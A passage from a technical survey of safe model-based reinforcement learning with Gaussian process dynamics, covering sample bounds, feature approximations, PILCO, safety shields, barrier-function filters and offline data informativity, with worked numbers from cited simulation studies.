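Prajapat and colleagues solve this by discarding such draws. After each step, the agent simulates the rest of the old plan from the new state and removes every draw whose path has moved by more than the tolerance and the noise can explain. The close draw always passes this test. The old plan is still safe for the remaining draws because the planner left enough room for the permitted movement.

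As a result, if a safe plan exists at the start, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ one exists at every later step and the system stays within its limits throughout the run. The proof requires bounded noise and a final region in which a known action keeps the system safe under every draw.

### How many functions are enough

The number of draws depends on the chance that a single draw is close to the truth. For a GP with mean zero, let

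$$\Pr\big(|f(z)| < \zeta \text{ at every input } z\big) = e^{-\phi(\zeta)} .$$

Mathematicians call this the small-ball probability. The exponent $\phi(\zeta)$ depends on the kernel and grows as the tolerance shrinks.

The truth is usually not zero, which makes a close draw less likely. If the difference between the true function and the prior mean has an RKHS norm of at most $B$, the probability falls by a factor of at most $e^{-B^2/2}$. For a state with $d$ coordinates and an independent GP for each, all $d$ functions must be close at once, so the probability is at least $p = e^{-d(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}$. All $M$ draws miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. This is no more than the permitted failure probability $\delta$ if

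$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)} .$$

Vignola and colleagues state the bound in this form, for draws from the GP before any data.

With $B = 1$, $\phi = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound requires 54 draws for one state coordinate and about 101,000 for four. The last column shows the probability that the same argument guarantees if the agent makes only 30 draws:

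| State coordinates | Draws required | Guaranteed probability that 30 draws include a close one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 92% |
| 2 | 682 | 18% |
| 4 | about 101,000 | 0.14% |
| 6 | about 15 million | 0.0009% |

For one coordinate, raising the confidence by reducing $\delta$ to 0.001 increases the number of draws only from 54 to 81. A larger norm bound increases it much more, with $B = 3$ requiring about 3,060 draws.

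The value $\phi = 2$ is also optimistic. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and the domain contains ten inputs so far apart that their values are nearly independent. A draw that stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere must do so at all ten inputs, so $\phi = 2$ requires a tolerance $\zeta$ of at least 1.3. That tolerance is useless because, with $B = 1$, the true function never differs from the prior mean by more than 1. For a tolerance of 0.1, $\phi$ is at least 25, and the bound requires more than 700 billion draws for a single coordinate.

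Prajapat and colleagues derive how the number of draws grows as the tolerance shrinks. The number grows like $e^{\phi}$, and the bound on $\phi$ depends on the kernel. Let $D$ be the number of state variables and actions that enter the unknown function. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\phi$ grows at most like $(\log 1/\zeta)^{D+1}$, and for a Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$, at most like $(1/\zeta)^{D/\nu}$. With a Matérn kernel, $D = 5$ and $\nu = 5/2$, halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on $\phi$ by four, which turns a thousand draws into about a trillion.

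### What the simulations used

These numbers would rule the method out if the agent had to draw from the prior. Prajapat and colleagues instead condition the GP on data before drawing from it, so the draws cluster around the posterior mean. Their theorem replaces $B^2/2$ with a constant that the agent can compute from the data. It also replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/2$, unless the measurement noise has a known bound.

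The whole controller was tested on a simulated pendulum, where the unknown part of the dynamics is a single function of two variables. With 36 data points and a tolerance of 0.002, 70 draws were enough for the required safety of 99.9%. The controller brought the pendulum upright and stayed within all limits.

The car's dynamics include three unknown functions of the same two inputs, and the GP had 45 noise-free data points. Prajapat and colleagues predicted the car's path for a given sequence of actions using 200, 20,000 and 20 million draws. The predicted region narrowed as the number of draws increased, and with enough draws it fitted inside the track.

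In both examples, the unknown part of the dynamics is small, since the designer supplies the rest. The guarantee in these runs also rests on an estimate, because Prajapat and colleagues counted how many posterior draws stayed within the tolerance of the mean instead of using a proven upper bound on $\phi$. If that count is too high, the true probability of safety is lower than 99.9%.

Even with 70 draws, one step of the pendulum's optimiser took about 105 milliseconds on a graphics card, while the simulated time step was 15 milliseconds. The controller would have to run about seven times faster to control a real pendulum at that rate.

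Vignola and colleagues use 30 draws in all their GP experiments, chosen to match ActSafe's computation. They acknowledge that their bound can be large and report that far fewer draws gave safe policies in practice. In their main experiments, they draw a fresh value at each step instead of following one sampled function throughout. This is faster, but the values at different steps no longer come from the same function, and they say their theory does not cover this.

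A few draws often suffice because a plan is safe as soon as one draw is at least as dangerous as the truth along that plan, while the theorem requires a draw that matches the truth everywhere. For example, a car may drift sideways by an unknown amount. If the true drift equals the GP's mean prediction, the chance that all 30 draws drift less is about one in a billion. If it is three standard deviations above the mean, that chance is 96%. Thirty draws therefore protect the agent well against dynamics that are typical under the GP, but poorly against unusual ones. The theorem needs so many more draws because it covers every function that satisfies the norm bound, including the unusual ones.

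### The cost of more data

More data would reduce the number of draws and shrink the ellipsoids, but it would also slow the GP down. Exact GP regression factorises a matrix with one row and one column per data point, so computation time grows with the cube of the number of points. A robot that records 60 transitions per second collects 10,000 data points in under three minutes.

Many faster approximations exist, but they can make a model overconfident. An approximation with a limited set of features cannot represent every function that the full GP can. With enough data, its standard deviation still shrinks towards zero, even where the true function has a component that the features cannot reproduce. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) present an approximation with an error bound that holds at all inputs at once,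 which SafeMPC needs. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier approximation had such a bound.

Their method uses the fact that kernels such as the squared-exponential are mixtures of waves of different frequencies. It picks frequencies from a regular grid, gives each a weight $\lambda_q$ that falls rapidly as the frequency rises, and keeps only those with the largest weights. Each frequency contributes a sine and a cosine, and with a constant this makes $M$ features. GP regression then becomes Bayesian linear regression on these features, and the matrix has $M$ rows instead of one for each of the $N$ data points:

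| Operation | Full GP | Trigonometric features |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation while tuning the kernel | $N^3$ | $M^3$ |
| Adding one data point | $N^2$ | $M^2$ |
| Predicting the mean at one input | $N$ | $M$ |

Let $Pg$ be the part of the true function $g$ that the retained features can represent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every input $z$ and every number of data points $N$,

$$|g(z)-\mu_N(z)| \le |g(z)-Pg(z)| + \beta_N\,\sigma_N(z),$$

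$$\beta_N = B + \frac{R}{\sigma}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det(I+\Phi^\top\Phi/\sigma^2)}}{\delta}} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\big\|\Phi^\top(Pg-g)\big\|_{V^{-1}} .$$

Here $R$ bounds the tails of the noise, $\sigma$ is the noise standard deviation in the model, $\Phi$ contains the features of all data points, and $V = \Phi^\top\Phi+\sigma^2 I$. In the last term, $Pg-g$ stands for its values at the data points, and $\|v\|_{V^{-1}}$ means $\sqrt{v^\top V^{-1}v}$.

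This is the usual bound for a GP plus two terms that contain the difference between $g$ and $Pg$. One accounts for the part of $g$ that the features leave out at $z$, and the other accounts for how the missing part distorts the fit. For the squared-exponential kernel, the missing part is at most $2B$ times the square root of the sum of the discarded weights. The designer can therefore choose an accuracy and then keep enough frequencies to achieve it.

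Jagdt and colleagues tested the method in SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum whose known model had a slightly wrong mass. They required the missing part to be at most 0.000005 for one state coordinate, with a noise standard deviation of 0.0005. With 400 data points, the distortion term adds at most 0.2 to $\beta_N$, compared with a norm bound of 20. This helps explain why, over 50 runs for each dataset size, the agent with trigonometric features gained about as much information as the agent with the full GP and explored similar regions. The distortion term can grow with the square root of the number of data points, so keeping it small on much larger datasets requires more features.

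With the features, the computing time per planning step, averaged over 100 runs, hardly depended on the amount of data, whereas the full GP slowed down as data accumulated. The features saved time only on the larger datasets. Their computing time also varied more between runs, because the number of features depends on the kernel settings the agent learns.

The norm bound came from noise-free samples of the model error, which are available in simulation but not on a real robot. The proof also assumes that the unknown function repeats outside the domain, because waves on a regular grid of frequencies repeat. Jagdt and colleagues set the period to 1.2 times the width of the domain and show that the resulting error falls rapidly as the gap between the period and the domain width grows relative to the length scale. The main factor in their one-dimensional formula is 0.0003 if the length scale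 is a twentieth of the domain width, but 0.61 if it is a fifth. For very smooth dynamics, which have a long length scale, this period may be too short for the formula to guarantee a small error.

The number of features also grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the ten lowest frequencies matter along each axis, the method needs 21 features for one input and about 4,200 for the pendulum's three. A full GP would then take less computation until it had more than about 4,200 data points. For a car with four state variables and two actions, the method would need about five million features.

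## Simulation studies: data saved, violations and lost reward

The bounds in the proofs often require far more data than an agent needs in practice. Researchers can use simulations to measure directly how much data the agent needs, how many safety violations it commits, and how much reward it gives up by being cautious.

### PILCO and the value of a dynamics model

The best-known evidence that a GP saves data comes from an algorithm with no safety limits at all. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, describe a loop with five steps:

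1. The agent takes random actions for a short time and records what happens.
2. It fits a GP to all the data so far.
3. It uses moment matching to predict the states of a whole episode under its current policy, and from these it computes the expected cost.
4. It adjusts the policy along the exact gradient of that cost until the cost stops falling.
5. It runs the new policy once on the real system, adds the data and returns to step 2.

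Nearly all the trial and error happens inside the model. Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested the algorithm on a physical cart-pole, a cart on a track with a freely swinging pendulum that the agent must swing up and balance. The agent learned a policy with 305 parameters from 17.5 seconds of interaction.

Seven earlier methods, published between 1999 and 2010, had also learned a cart-pole task without expert knowledge, and each needed at least ten times as much interaction. Two of them only had to balance the pole, which should be easier than also swinging it up. But the times come from separate papers with different set-ups, and only two of the earlier methods learned a dynamics model. The gap therefore includes both the benefit of having a model and the benefit of using a GP as that model.

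A second experiment tests what the GP's uncertainty contributes. On a simulated cart-pole, Deisenroth and Rasmussen kept the GP's mean prediction but discarded its uncertainty, and the agent failed to learn the task. Its first data contained no states near the upright position, so the model's predictions there were nearly worthless, but the agent planned as if they were exact.

The uncertainty also affects where the agent goes. PILCO's cost for a state $x$ is

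$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_{\text{target}}\|^2}{\sigma_c^2}\right),$$

which is close to 1 everywhere except near the target. Take one dimension, $\sigma_c = 1$ and a predicted state 3 units from the target. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected cost is 0.9999. If the standard deviation is 2, the expected cost falls to 0.88, because the state might turn out to be near the target. An agent that is far from its goal therefore prefers uncertain outcomes. This helps it explore, but it is the opposite of what a safe agent should do near a limit.

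PILCO's agents failed while they learned. In a realistic simulation of a robotic unicycle with 12 state variables, the agent needed about 20 trials and 20 to 30 seconds of experience to learn. The first five trials used random actions, and the unicycle soon fell over in each.

### Estimating the risk before each run

Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, added a safety check between steps 4 and 5. The model already predicts a Gaussian distribution for the state at each step, so the agent can compute the probability $q_t$ that the state at step $t$ is safe. It then estimates the probability that the whole episode is safe as

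$$Q = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t .$$

The agent maximises $R + \xi Q$, where $R$ is the expected reward and $\xi$ is a weight on safety. It runs a policy on the system only if $Q$ exceeds a threshold; otherwise, it raises $\xi$ and searches again. If $Q$ is well above the threshold, the agent runs the policy and lowers $\xi$ for the next search. With a threshold of 0.9 and 50 steps, each step must be safe with a probability of about 0.998 on average.

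In the first test by Polymenakos and colleagues, the agent controlled one of two simulated cars approaching the same junction. They compared the method with a version of PILCO that adds a fixed-weight penalty for states near a collision. Each method had 48 training runs of at most 15 trials on the system.

| Method | Trials | Collisions | Collisions per trial | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
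| Fixed weight of 1 | 720 | 614 | 85% | 5.06 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 720 | 32 | 4.4% | 9.87 |
| Fixed weight of 20 | 720 | 81 | 11% | 9.96 |
| Adaptive weight and safety check | 526 | 30 | 5.7% | 8.89 |

The best fixed weight was about as safe as the adaptive method, but had a slightly higher cost. The main benefit of the adaptive method is that it avoids the search for that weight. On a real road, trying a weight of 1 would have caused hundreds of crashes. The safety check can be too strict. In one of the 48 runs, the agent never found a policy it was allowed to try.

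The second test was a heating problem with two rooms that share an air supply. The agent had to warm one room from 15°C to 20°C without letting the other exceed 20.5°C. Ordinary PILCO broke the limit in 4.5 of 5 episodes on average. The safe version never broke it, and its temperature error was nearly the same (0.95, against 0.94 for ordinary PILCO). In a third test, with a simulated swimming robot, the safe version broke its limits in one episode out of ten, the same rate as its permitted risk.

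None of these agents was safe from the start, because the GP cannot estimate risk without data. For the swimmer, that data came from ten episodes of random actions, which the reported violations exclude.

Polymenakos (2020), in *Safe Model Based Policy Search*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, gives the simulators' equations, which are linear for both the cars and the heated rooms. The heating model has seven state variables, one action and a constant term, so without disturbances nine sufficiently varied transitions would determine it. The agent started with 288 transitions. Polymenakos notes that standard methods could produce an optimal controller for either system and that a comparison would be informative. Until someone makes that comparison, the two tests show that a GP can learn such systems safely, but not that a GP is necessary.

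The thesis also gives an example in which the risk estimate would fail. Paths that start more than 1 unit from zero never return to zero, and moment matching misses them.

### A shield with a backup controller

A check before each episode cannot help if something goes wrong halfway through. Goodall and Belardinelli check every action instead. Their method, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, is a shield, a layer between the learned policy and the system that can replace an unsafe action. It requires a linear backup controller and an invariant set in which that controller keeps the system forever. At each time step:

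1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The GP predicts the state after that action, and then the states that would follow if the backup controller took over for the next $N$ steps. Moment matching gives each predicted state a mean and a covariance, which define an ellipsoid.
3. The shield checks that every ellipsoid lies within the safety limits and that the last one lies inside the invariant set.
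4. If both conditions hold, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

Suppose a cart-pole's learned policy selects a hard push to the right. The pole will tilt, but the GP predicts that the backup controller could bring it upright again before it passes the limit, so the shield allows the push. If the pole is already leaning, the same push may tilt it too far for the backup controller to recover, so the backup controller acts instead. The agent can therefore leave the invariant set as long as the backup controller can bring it back.

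The agent trains its policy in simulations run with the GP, much as in PILCO. It picks states it has visited and simulates the unshielded policy for 16 steps from each, so it can try any action without risk. A simulated path that breaks a limit ends immediately and earns no further reward.

The theorem behind the shield bounds an episode's failure probability by the sum of the failure probabilities permitted at each step. With 0.0001 per step, it guarantees safety with a probability of at least 0.98 over 200 steps and at least 0.90 over 1,000 steps. The theorem assumes that the system starts inside the invariant set, disturbances are bounded, the GP is calibrated, and the predicted states are close enough to Gaussian for moment matching to be accurate.

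The promised figures are optimistic even under these assumptions. The size of the ellipsoids limits the chance of crossing one flat boundary at one predicted step to 0.0001. Cart-pole has four boundaries, two for the position and two for the angle. Over 20 predicted steps, the chances could add up to 0.008 per decision, and over 200 decisions to more than 1. A strict sum therefore does not give 0.98, although the real risk is probably far lower because most ellipsoids lie well inside the limits.

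Goodall and Belardinelli tested the Gaussian assumption by drawing 5,000 samples of each predicted state. On cart-pole, most of the listed steps passed. On the obstacle tasks, where a point must steer around a forbidden area, every step from the 12th to the 20th failed. These departures from a Gaussian were small, but 5,000 samples are enough to detect small departures. Even a pass would not show that the tails are Gaussian, because a tail with a probability of 0.0001 would contain, on average, only 0.5 of the 5,000 samples.

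### Ten tasks and four baselines

The shield was compared with two pairs of methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) and PPO-Lagrangian learn a policy without a dynamics model and only limit the expected cost. Model predictive shielding (MPS) and its extension DMPS also use a backup controller, but they predict with the simulator's exact equations.

At the end of training, the GP shield, MPS and DMPS each had a measured safety probability of 1.0 in all ten tasks, averaged over five runs. CPO reached 1.0 in only two tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian in one. The table gives the average return (total reward) in six of the tasks, with CPO's safety probability in brackets.

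| Task | GP shield | DMPS | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance only | 200 | 200 | 200 (1.00) |
| Cart-pole with a target velocity ("cartpole2") | 30.7 | 65.1 | 152 (0.98) |
| Mountain car | 91.3 | 81.2 | −30.4 (0.995) |
| Second obstacle task | 22.9 | 20.2 | 15.3 (0.94) |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 | 22.8 | 22.9 (0.97) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (0.98) |

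On the balancing task, the model let the policy reach the best possible performance with less than a tenth of the data that CPO and PPO-Lagrangian needed.

The GP shield roughly kept up with methods that knew the dynamics exactly. The paper reports that the shield had the highest return among the strictly safe methods in seven of the ten tasks, but two of the seven are ties, and in three obstacle tasks its lead over DMPS is smaller than the standard errors.

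The shield did not keep the agent safe throughout training. The agent starts with random experience, and the shield sometimes approves actions it should reject until the GP is calibrated. The learning curves show violations during this period. The agent could avoid them by leaving the backup controller in charge at first, but it would learn little about the effects of other actions from data collected under a single linear controller. The figure of 1.0 applies to the agent after training, so a designer who must avoid crashes during training would need a better initial model.

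### What the shield cost

The largest loss of reward was on cartpole2, where the reward was 30.7 with the GP shield and 152 with CPO. With CPO, the agent failed in about 2% of episodes. Giving up this much reward to avoid failures is clearly not worthwhile for a toy cart, but it may be for a vehicle with passengers, where a failure is more serious.

DMPS used the exact dynamics and still reached a reward of only 65.1, so much of the lost reward probably comes from requiring that a simple backup controller always be able to recover. Uncertainty in the GP may account for the rest, but the standard errors of 10.4 and 23.1 are too large to be sure, and the two methods also train their policies differently.

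In Hopper, the robot receives 1 point per step for staying upright and more for moving forward. The shield overrode the learned policy at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the robot stood still and collected exactly 1,000 points, with no reward for forward movement. This happened because the designers had linearised the simulator around a standing posture and found an invariant set that was tiny compared with the range of motion in a hop. From almost any state, the predicted path failed to end inside that set. The perfect safety score on this task is therefore evidence about the backup controller, not the GP.

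Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the baselines make the comparison unequal in both directions:

| Method | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|
| CPO, PPO-Lagrangian | No dynamics and no backup controller |
| GP shield | Backup controller, invariant set, bound on the disturbances, size of the sensor noise |
| MPS, DMPS | The exact dynamics, in a version of each task without disturbances or sensor noise |

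If the GP shield is safer than CPO, the reason may be the GP or the backup controller, which CPO lacks. The supplied backup controllers and invariant sets also contain more knowledge than the table suggests, because the designers computed them from the simulator's equations. In a real application with unknown dynamics, the designers would need another way to obtain them.

A cleaner experiment would give every method the same backup controller and vary only the model. Least squares would be a natural model to include, because six of the ten tasks (the four obstacle tasks and the two road tasks) have linear dynamics.

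### Dynamics that are affine in the action

Many machines fall between the linear model and the general GP. Their dynamics are curved in the state but follow a straight line in the action:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + g(x_t)\,u_t .$$

Engineers call such dynamics control-affine. A cart-pole's acceleration, for example, depends on the pole's angle and speed in a complicated way, but at any given angle and speed, each extra newton of force changes the acceleration by the same amount.

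This structure simplifies a common kind of safety filter, which relies on a control barrier function. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside. The filter then requires

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t)$$

for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the system may approach the boundary but not cross it. If the learned policy proposes an action that breaks this condition, the filter picks the closest action that satisfies it.

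Suppose $h(x) = 1 - x^2$, $\gamma = 0.7$, the state is 0.5 and the model predicts a next state of $0.6 + 0.5u$. The filter requires $1-(0.6+0.5u)^2 \ge 0.225$, which holds for $u$ between about −2.96 and 0.56. If the policy proposes 1, the filter reduces it to 0.56. The permitted actions form a single interval because $h$ curves downwards and the prediction is linear in $u$. With several actions they form a convex set, and a standard solver reliably finds the point closest to the proposed action. If the action instead enters the model through a squared-exponential kernel or a sine wave, the permitted set can have holes and separate pieces, and a solver may return a poor action or take longer to find a good one.

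Earlier filters of this kind often assumed that $g$ was known and learned only a state-dependent correction. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, learn corrections to both $f$ and $g$. The designers' model of their quadrotor uses a mass of 0.8 instead of the true 1.0, so it overestimates the acceleration from any thrust by 25%. Because this error grows with the thrust, a correction that depends only on the state cannot remove it.

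The model is a regression on 100 random sine and cosine features of the state, with separate features for each action. Such approximations tend to underestimate their own uncertainty, so the filter uses past prediction errors instead of the model's error bars. It records how far the predicted barrier condition was from the true one at past steps, and adds a margin $S$ that would have covered nearly all of those errors. In the example above, a margin of 0.1 would lower the largest permitted action from 0.56 to 0.44. The filter becomes stricter after each error that exceeds the margin and relaxes slightly after each error that doesn't.

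Adaptive conformal prediction needs no norm bound $B$, but its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the long-run share of misses near a chosen level, here 2%, though several misses could occur in a row at a dangerous moment. The paper's theorem assumes that the level holds at each step.

Zhou and colleagues trained each agent 100 times and counted a run as safe only if the system stayed in the safe set during every training episode:

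| | Cart-pole | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 0% | 0% |
| Filter without a margin | 19% | 0% |
| Filter with a margin | 100% | 98% |

This is a stricter standard than a safety score at the end of training. The agents could meet it partly because they started with a physical model, although its parameters were wrong by 20% to 50%. Without the margin, the violations were mostly small: on the cart-pole, $h$ fell to −0.013 on average, on a scale where the centre of the safe set is 1.

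The table measures the value of the margin. To test the affine structure, Zhou and colleagues compared their model with one that uses ordinary random features. With the affine model, the filter took 0.38 milliseconds instead of 2.51 on the cart-pole, and 0.44 instead of 3.27 on the quadrotor. The affine model also earned more reward with the same number of features. They do not report how often the unstructured model would have been safe with the same margin, so the measured gains are only in speed and reward.

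Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, apply the same idea to larger simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah (a running robot) and a two-legged walker, each with a speed limit. They train the model on a million recorded transitions before the agent starts to act. A GP would handle that much data poorly, so they use an ensemble of neural networks, each affine in the action. Earlier work had found that forcing a model to be affine could make online training unstable, but with the recorded data, the affine ensemble fitted about as well as an unrestricted one.

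Sometimes no available action satisfies the barrier condition. The filter then allows a violation but penalizes it heavily, so the agent picks an action that breaks the condition only slightly. In five runs per task, the agent still broke the speed limit, but less often than PPO-Lagrangian and two similar baselines. On HalfCheetah, all methods had many violations because an episode continues after a violation. On Hopper and the walker, the baseline with the most violations also earned the most reward.

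The baselines did not have the million recorded transitions, which is as many as in all of the online training. Another weakness is that Narava and colleagues compute the margin from the average noise level that the networks predict and leave out the disagreement between the networks. If one network predicts a speed of 1 and another predicts 3, and each gives a standard deviation of 0.1, the filter uses a speed of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The margin therefore may not widen in unfamiliar states, where a GP's error bars would be most useful.

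### What a simulator can measure

In a simulator, researchers can run experiments that would be reckless or impossible on a real machine. Polymenakos and colleagues recorded 614 collisions, which showed that a penalty was too weak. When Zhou and colleagues switched off the margin, 81 of 100 cart-pole runs became unsafe. They also compared their agent's reward with that of a planner that knew the true dynamics.

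Small failure probabilities are hard to establish even in simulation. If all five training runs in a study end safely, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If all 100 runs end safely, this limit falls to 3%. The quadrotor's 98 out of 100 are compatible with a failure rate between about 0.2% and 7%.

More runs would narrow these ranges, but only for the simulated system. The agents faced errors the experimenters had chosen, such as a wrong mass, a wind that followed a sine wave, or disturbances drawn from a range the designers knew. The agents also observed every state variable, with little or no noise. These experiments did not test the models against problems such as a worn bearing or a delayed sensor.

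A simulation can also pause while the agent computes. For a cart-pole GP with 1,000 data points, Goodall and Belardinelli found that the shield took 1.7 seconds to choose one action with a recovery horizon of 20 steps, and 6.5 seconds with 100 steps. Checking 5,000 sampled paths over 100 steps took almost two minutes, and by their formula a failure probability of 0.0001 per step would require about 46,000 paths. The shield is much faster than sampling, but still far too slow to keep a real pole upright.

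## Learning from fixed datasets

An offline agent can use only a log that someone else recorded. In the first worked example with a squared-exponential kernel, a measurement at 1.2 moved the edge of the agent's certified range from about 1.22 to about 1.6. An offline agent with the same first observation cannot take that measurement, so its edge stays at about 1.22. It can look for a better policy within this range but cannot widen it. Its safety therefore depends on which states and actions the log covers, and on how much the assumed class of dynamics lets it infer from each logged transition.

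### Two systems, one log

Even with linear dynamics, a long log can leave the most important question open. Suppose a machine follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$ without noise, and its log comes from the controller $u = -0.5x$. Every logged transition then satisfies $x_{t+1} = (a - 0.5b)\,x_t$, so the log reveals only $a - 0.5b$, however long it is. If that equals 0.6, these two systems fit it equally well:

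| $a$ | $b$ | Coefficient under $u=-0.5x$ | Coefficient under $u=-x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 2.6 | 4 | 0.6 | −1.4 |

An engineer who wants the state to settle faster might switch to $u = -x$. If $b = 1$, the state shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step. If $b = 4$, the state changes sign and its magnitude grows by 40% at each step, so a deviation of 1 exceeds 5 in magnitude after five steps.

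Under a gain $K$, the closed-loop coefficient is $0.6 + (0.5-K)\,b$. If $b$ could be anything, only the current gain, 0.5, is stable for every system that fits the log. But if the designers already know that $b$ lies between 0.5 and 2, any gain between 0.3 and 1.3 is stable.

One step with a different action also removes the ambiguity. If the log contains a step at state 1 with action 0, the next state equals $a$, which is either 1.1 or 2.6. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) shows that noise-free data determine $A$ and $B$ if and only if the matrix of stacked states and actions has rank $n+m$, where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of state and action variables. Here the rank must be 2, but the log of a single linear controller gives a matrix of rank 1.

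When the data are noisy, the accuracy of the estimate of $b$ also depends on the size of the deviations, as it did on the size of the exploration noise for Dean and colleagues. If the operators' actions differ from $-0.5x$ by random amounts as large as the noise, a hundred transitions determine $b$ to within about 0.1. If the deviations are a tenth of that size, the same accuracy takes 10,000 transitions, and an offline agent cannot make the deviations larger.

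### Safe control can need less than a full model

The same paper by van Waarde and colleagues shows that data can be good enough to stabilise a system without being good enough to identify it. One noise-free step from state 1 to state 0.6 under the action −0.5 proves that $u=-0.5x$ stabilises the system, even if a person, rather than a controller, chose that action. Finding the optimal controller for the LQR without limits, however, requires essentially the same data as identifying the system. In the example above, with cost $x^2+u^2$, the optimal gain is 0.70 if $b=1$ and 0.62 if $b=4$.

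*The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control* (2023) points out another problem that can arise with several state variables. Each system that fits the data may have a stabilising gain, but the designer has to pick one gain for all of them, and no such gain may exist. Suppose a system has two state variables and one action, and the log has just two steps. From state (0, 0), action 1 leads to (1, 0), and from there action 0 leads to (0, 1). These data determine $B$ and the first column of $A$ but leave the second column completely open. Every system that fits them is controllable, so each has a stabilising gain. But under any fixed gain, the sum of the closed-loop eigenvalues contains an unknown coefficient that can be arbitrarily large, so no gain stabilises all the systems.

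Noise enlarges the set of systems that fit the data, and the same test applies to the larger set. *Informativity conditions for data-driven control based on input-state data* (2022) gives an example with four transitions from a system with $a=1.5$ and $b=1$. The states are 0, 1.2, 3, 4.1 and 4.25, and the actions are 1, 1, −0.5 and −2. The paper limits how strongly the noise correlates with chosen signals, but a limit on the size of each disturbance illustrates the idea more simply. If that limit is 0.2, these four transitions are enough to confine $a$ to between 1.48 and 1.64 and $b$ to between 1 and 1.27, because the actions varied. The controller $u=-1.3x$ then gives a coefficient $a-1.3b$ between −0.05 and 0.28 for every possible pair, so it is certain to stabilise the system, which would diverge without control.

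### A dataset designed for safety

A GP with a squared-exponential kernel needs data throughout the region where the agent will operate. Zhao, He and Liu (2023) design a dataset with this coverage in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*. They assume that the dynamics are deterministic, that observations are noise-free, and that they can record the result of any action in any state.

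Their goal is to keep a distance $d$, such as the gap between a robot and a wall, above a minimum $d_{\min}$. Distance alone is a poor warning sign, because a fast robot may be far from the wall and still unable to stop. They therefore use a safety index, which in the version their theorem selects is

$$\phi(x) = d_{\min} - d - k\,\dot d ,$$

where $\dot d$ is the rate at which the distance changes and $k$ is a positive constant. The index must stay at or below zero. With $d_{\min} = 0.1$ metres and $k = 2.54$, a robot that approaches the wall at 0.1 metres per second must keep a distance of at least 0.354 metres.

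An action counts as safe if it brings the index of the next state below $\max(\phi(x)-\eta,\,0)$, where $\eta$ is a small positive number. An index that is already positive must therefore fall at every step. The true next state is unknown, so the safeguard tests an upper bound,

$$U(x,u) = \phi(\mu(x,u)) + L_\phi\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u),$$

which has the same form as the Lyapunov test of Berkenkamp and colleagues. Here $L_\phi$ limits how fast the index changes with the state. When a learning agent proposes an action that fails the test, the safeguard looks for a similar action that passes.

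The safeguard needs at least one such action in every state, and the dataset has to guarantee that there is one. Zhao and colleagues build it in four steps:

1. They lay a grid over the state space so that every state is within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point.
2. At each grid point they try actions until one raises $\dot d$ by more than a set amount, and they record that transition. The amount is half of the largest increase that is possible in the worst state.
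3. They fit the GP and check whether the grid is fine enough. If not, they reduce $\tau$ and start again.
4. They choose $k$ large enough for every recorded action to lower the index sufficiently.

The recorded action at a grid point also has to work for the states around it. As in the grid test of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the upper bound at the grid point must therefore beat the required level by a margin, here

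$$L_\phi L_f \tau + L_\phi \tau + 2 L_\phi \beta\tilde\sigma .$$

The first term accounts for the difference in the next state, which is bounded because $L_f$ limits how fast the dynamics change. The second accounts for the difference in the starting state's index. The third covers the GP's uncertainty between data points, which is at most $\tilde\sigma$. If $L_\phi$ and $L_f$ are 1, $\tau$ is 0.01 and $\beta\tilde\sigma$ is 0.02, the margin is 0.06. An action that passes with this margin at the grid point is safe for all states within 0.01 of that point, so a finite number of checks covers a continuous space.

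The constant $k$ sets how much the safeguard values slowing down compared with staying far away. A recorded action may let the distance shrink a little more while it reduces the speed of approach, and $k$ must be large enough for the second effect to win:

$$k > \frac{\eta + \text{loss of distance}}{\text{gain in } \dot d - \text{allowance for errors}} .$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, a loss of 0.01, a gain of 0.02 and an allowance of 0.005, $k$ must exceed 1.33. If a coarser grid raised the allowance to 0.02, no value of $k$ would work, so step 3 comes before step 4.

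Under these conditions, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every state has a safe action, and if the system's index is at or below zero, it remains so after the next step. If the confidence bound holds at all inputs at once, the same probability applies to a whole run. Zhao and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no one had given a formal guarantee for nonlinear systems from offline data before. Dean and colleagues had covered linear systems in their work on the constrained LQR.

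The theorem requires every state to have an action that raises $\dot d$. A robot arm with strong motors can meet this condition, but a car sliding on ice cannot.

### From the robot arm to Safety Gym

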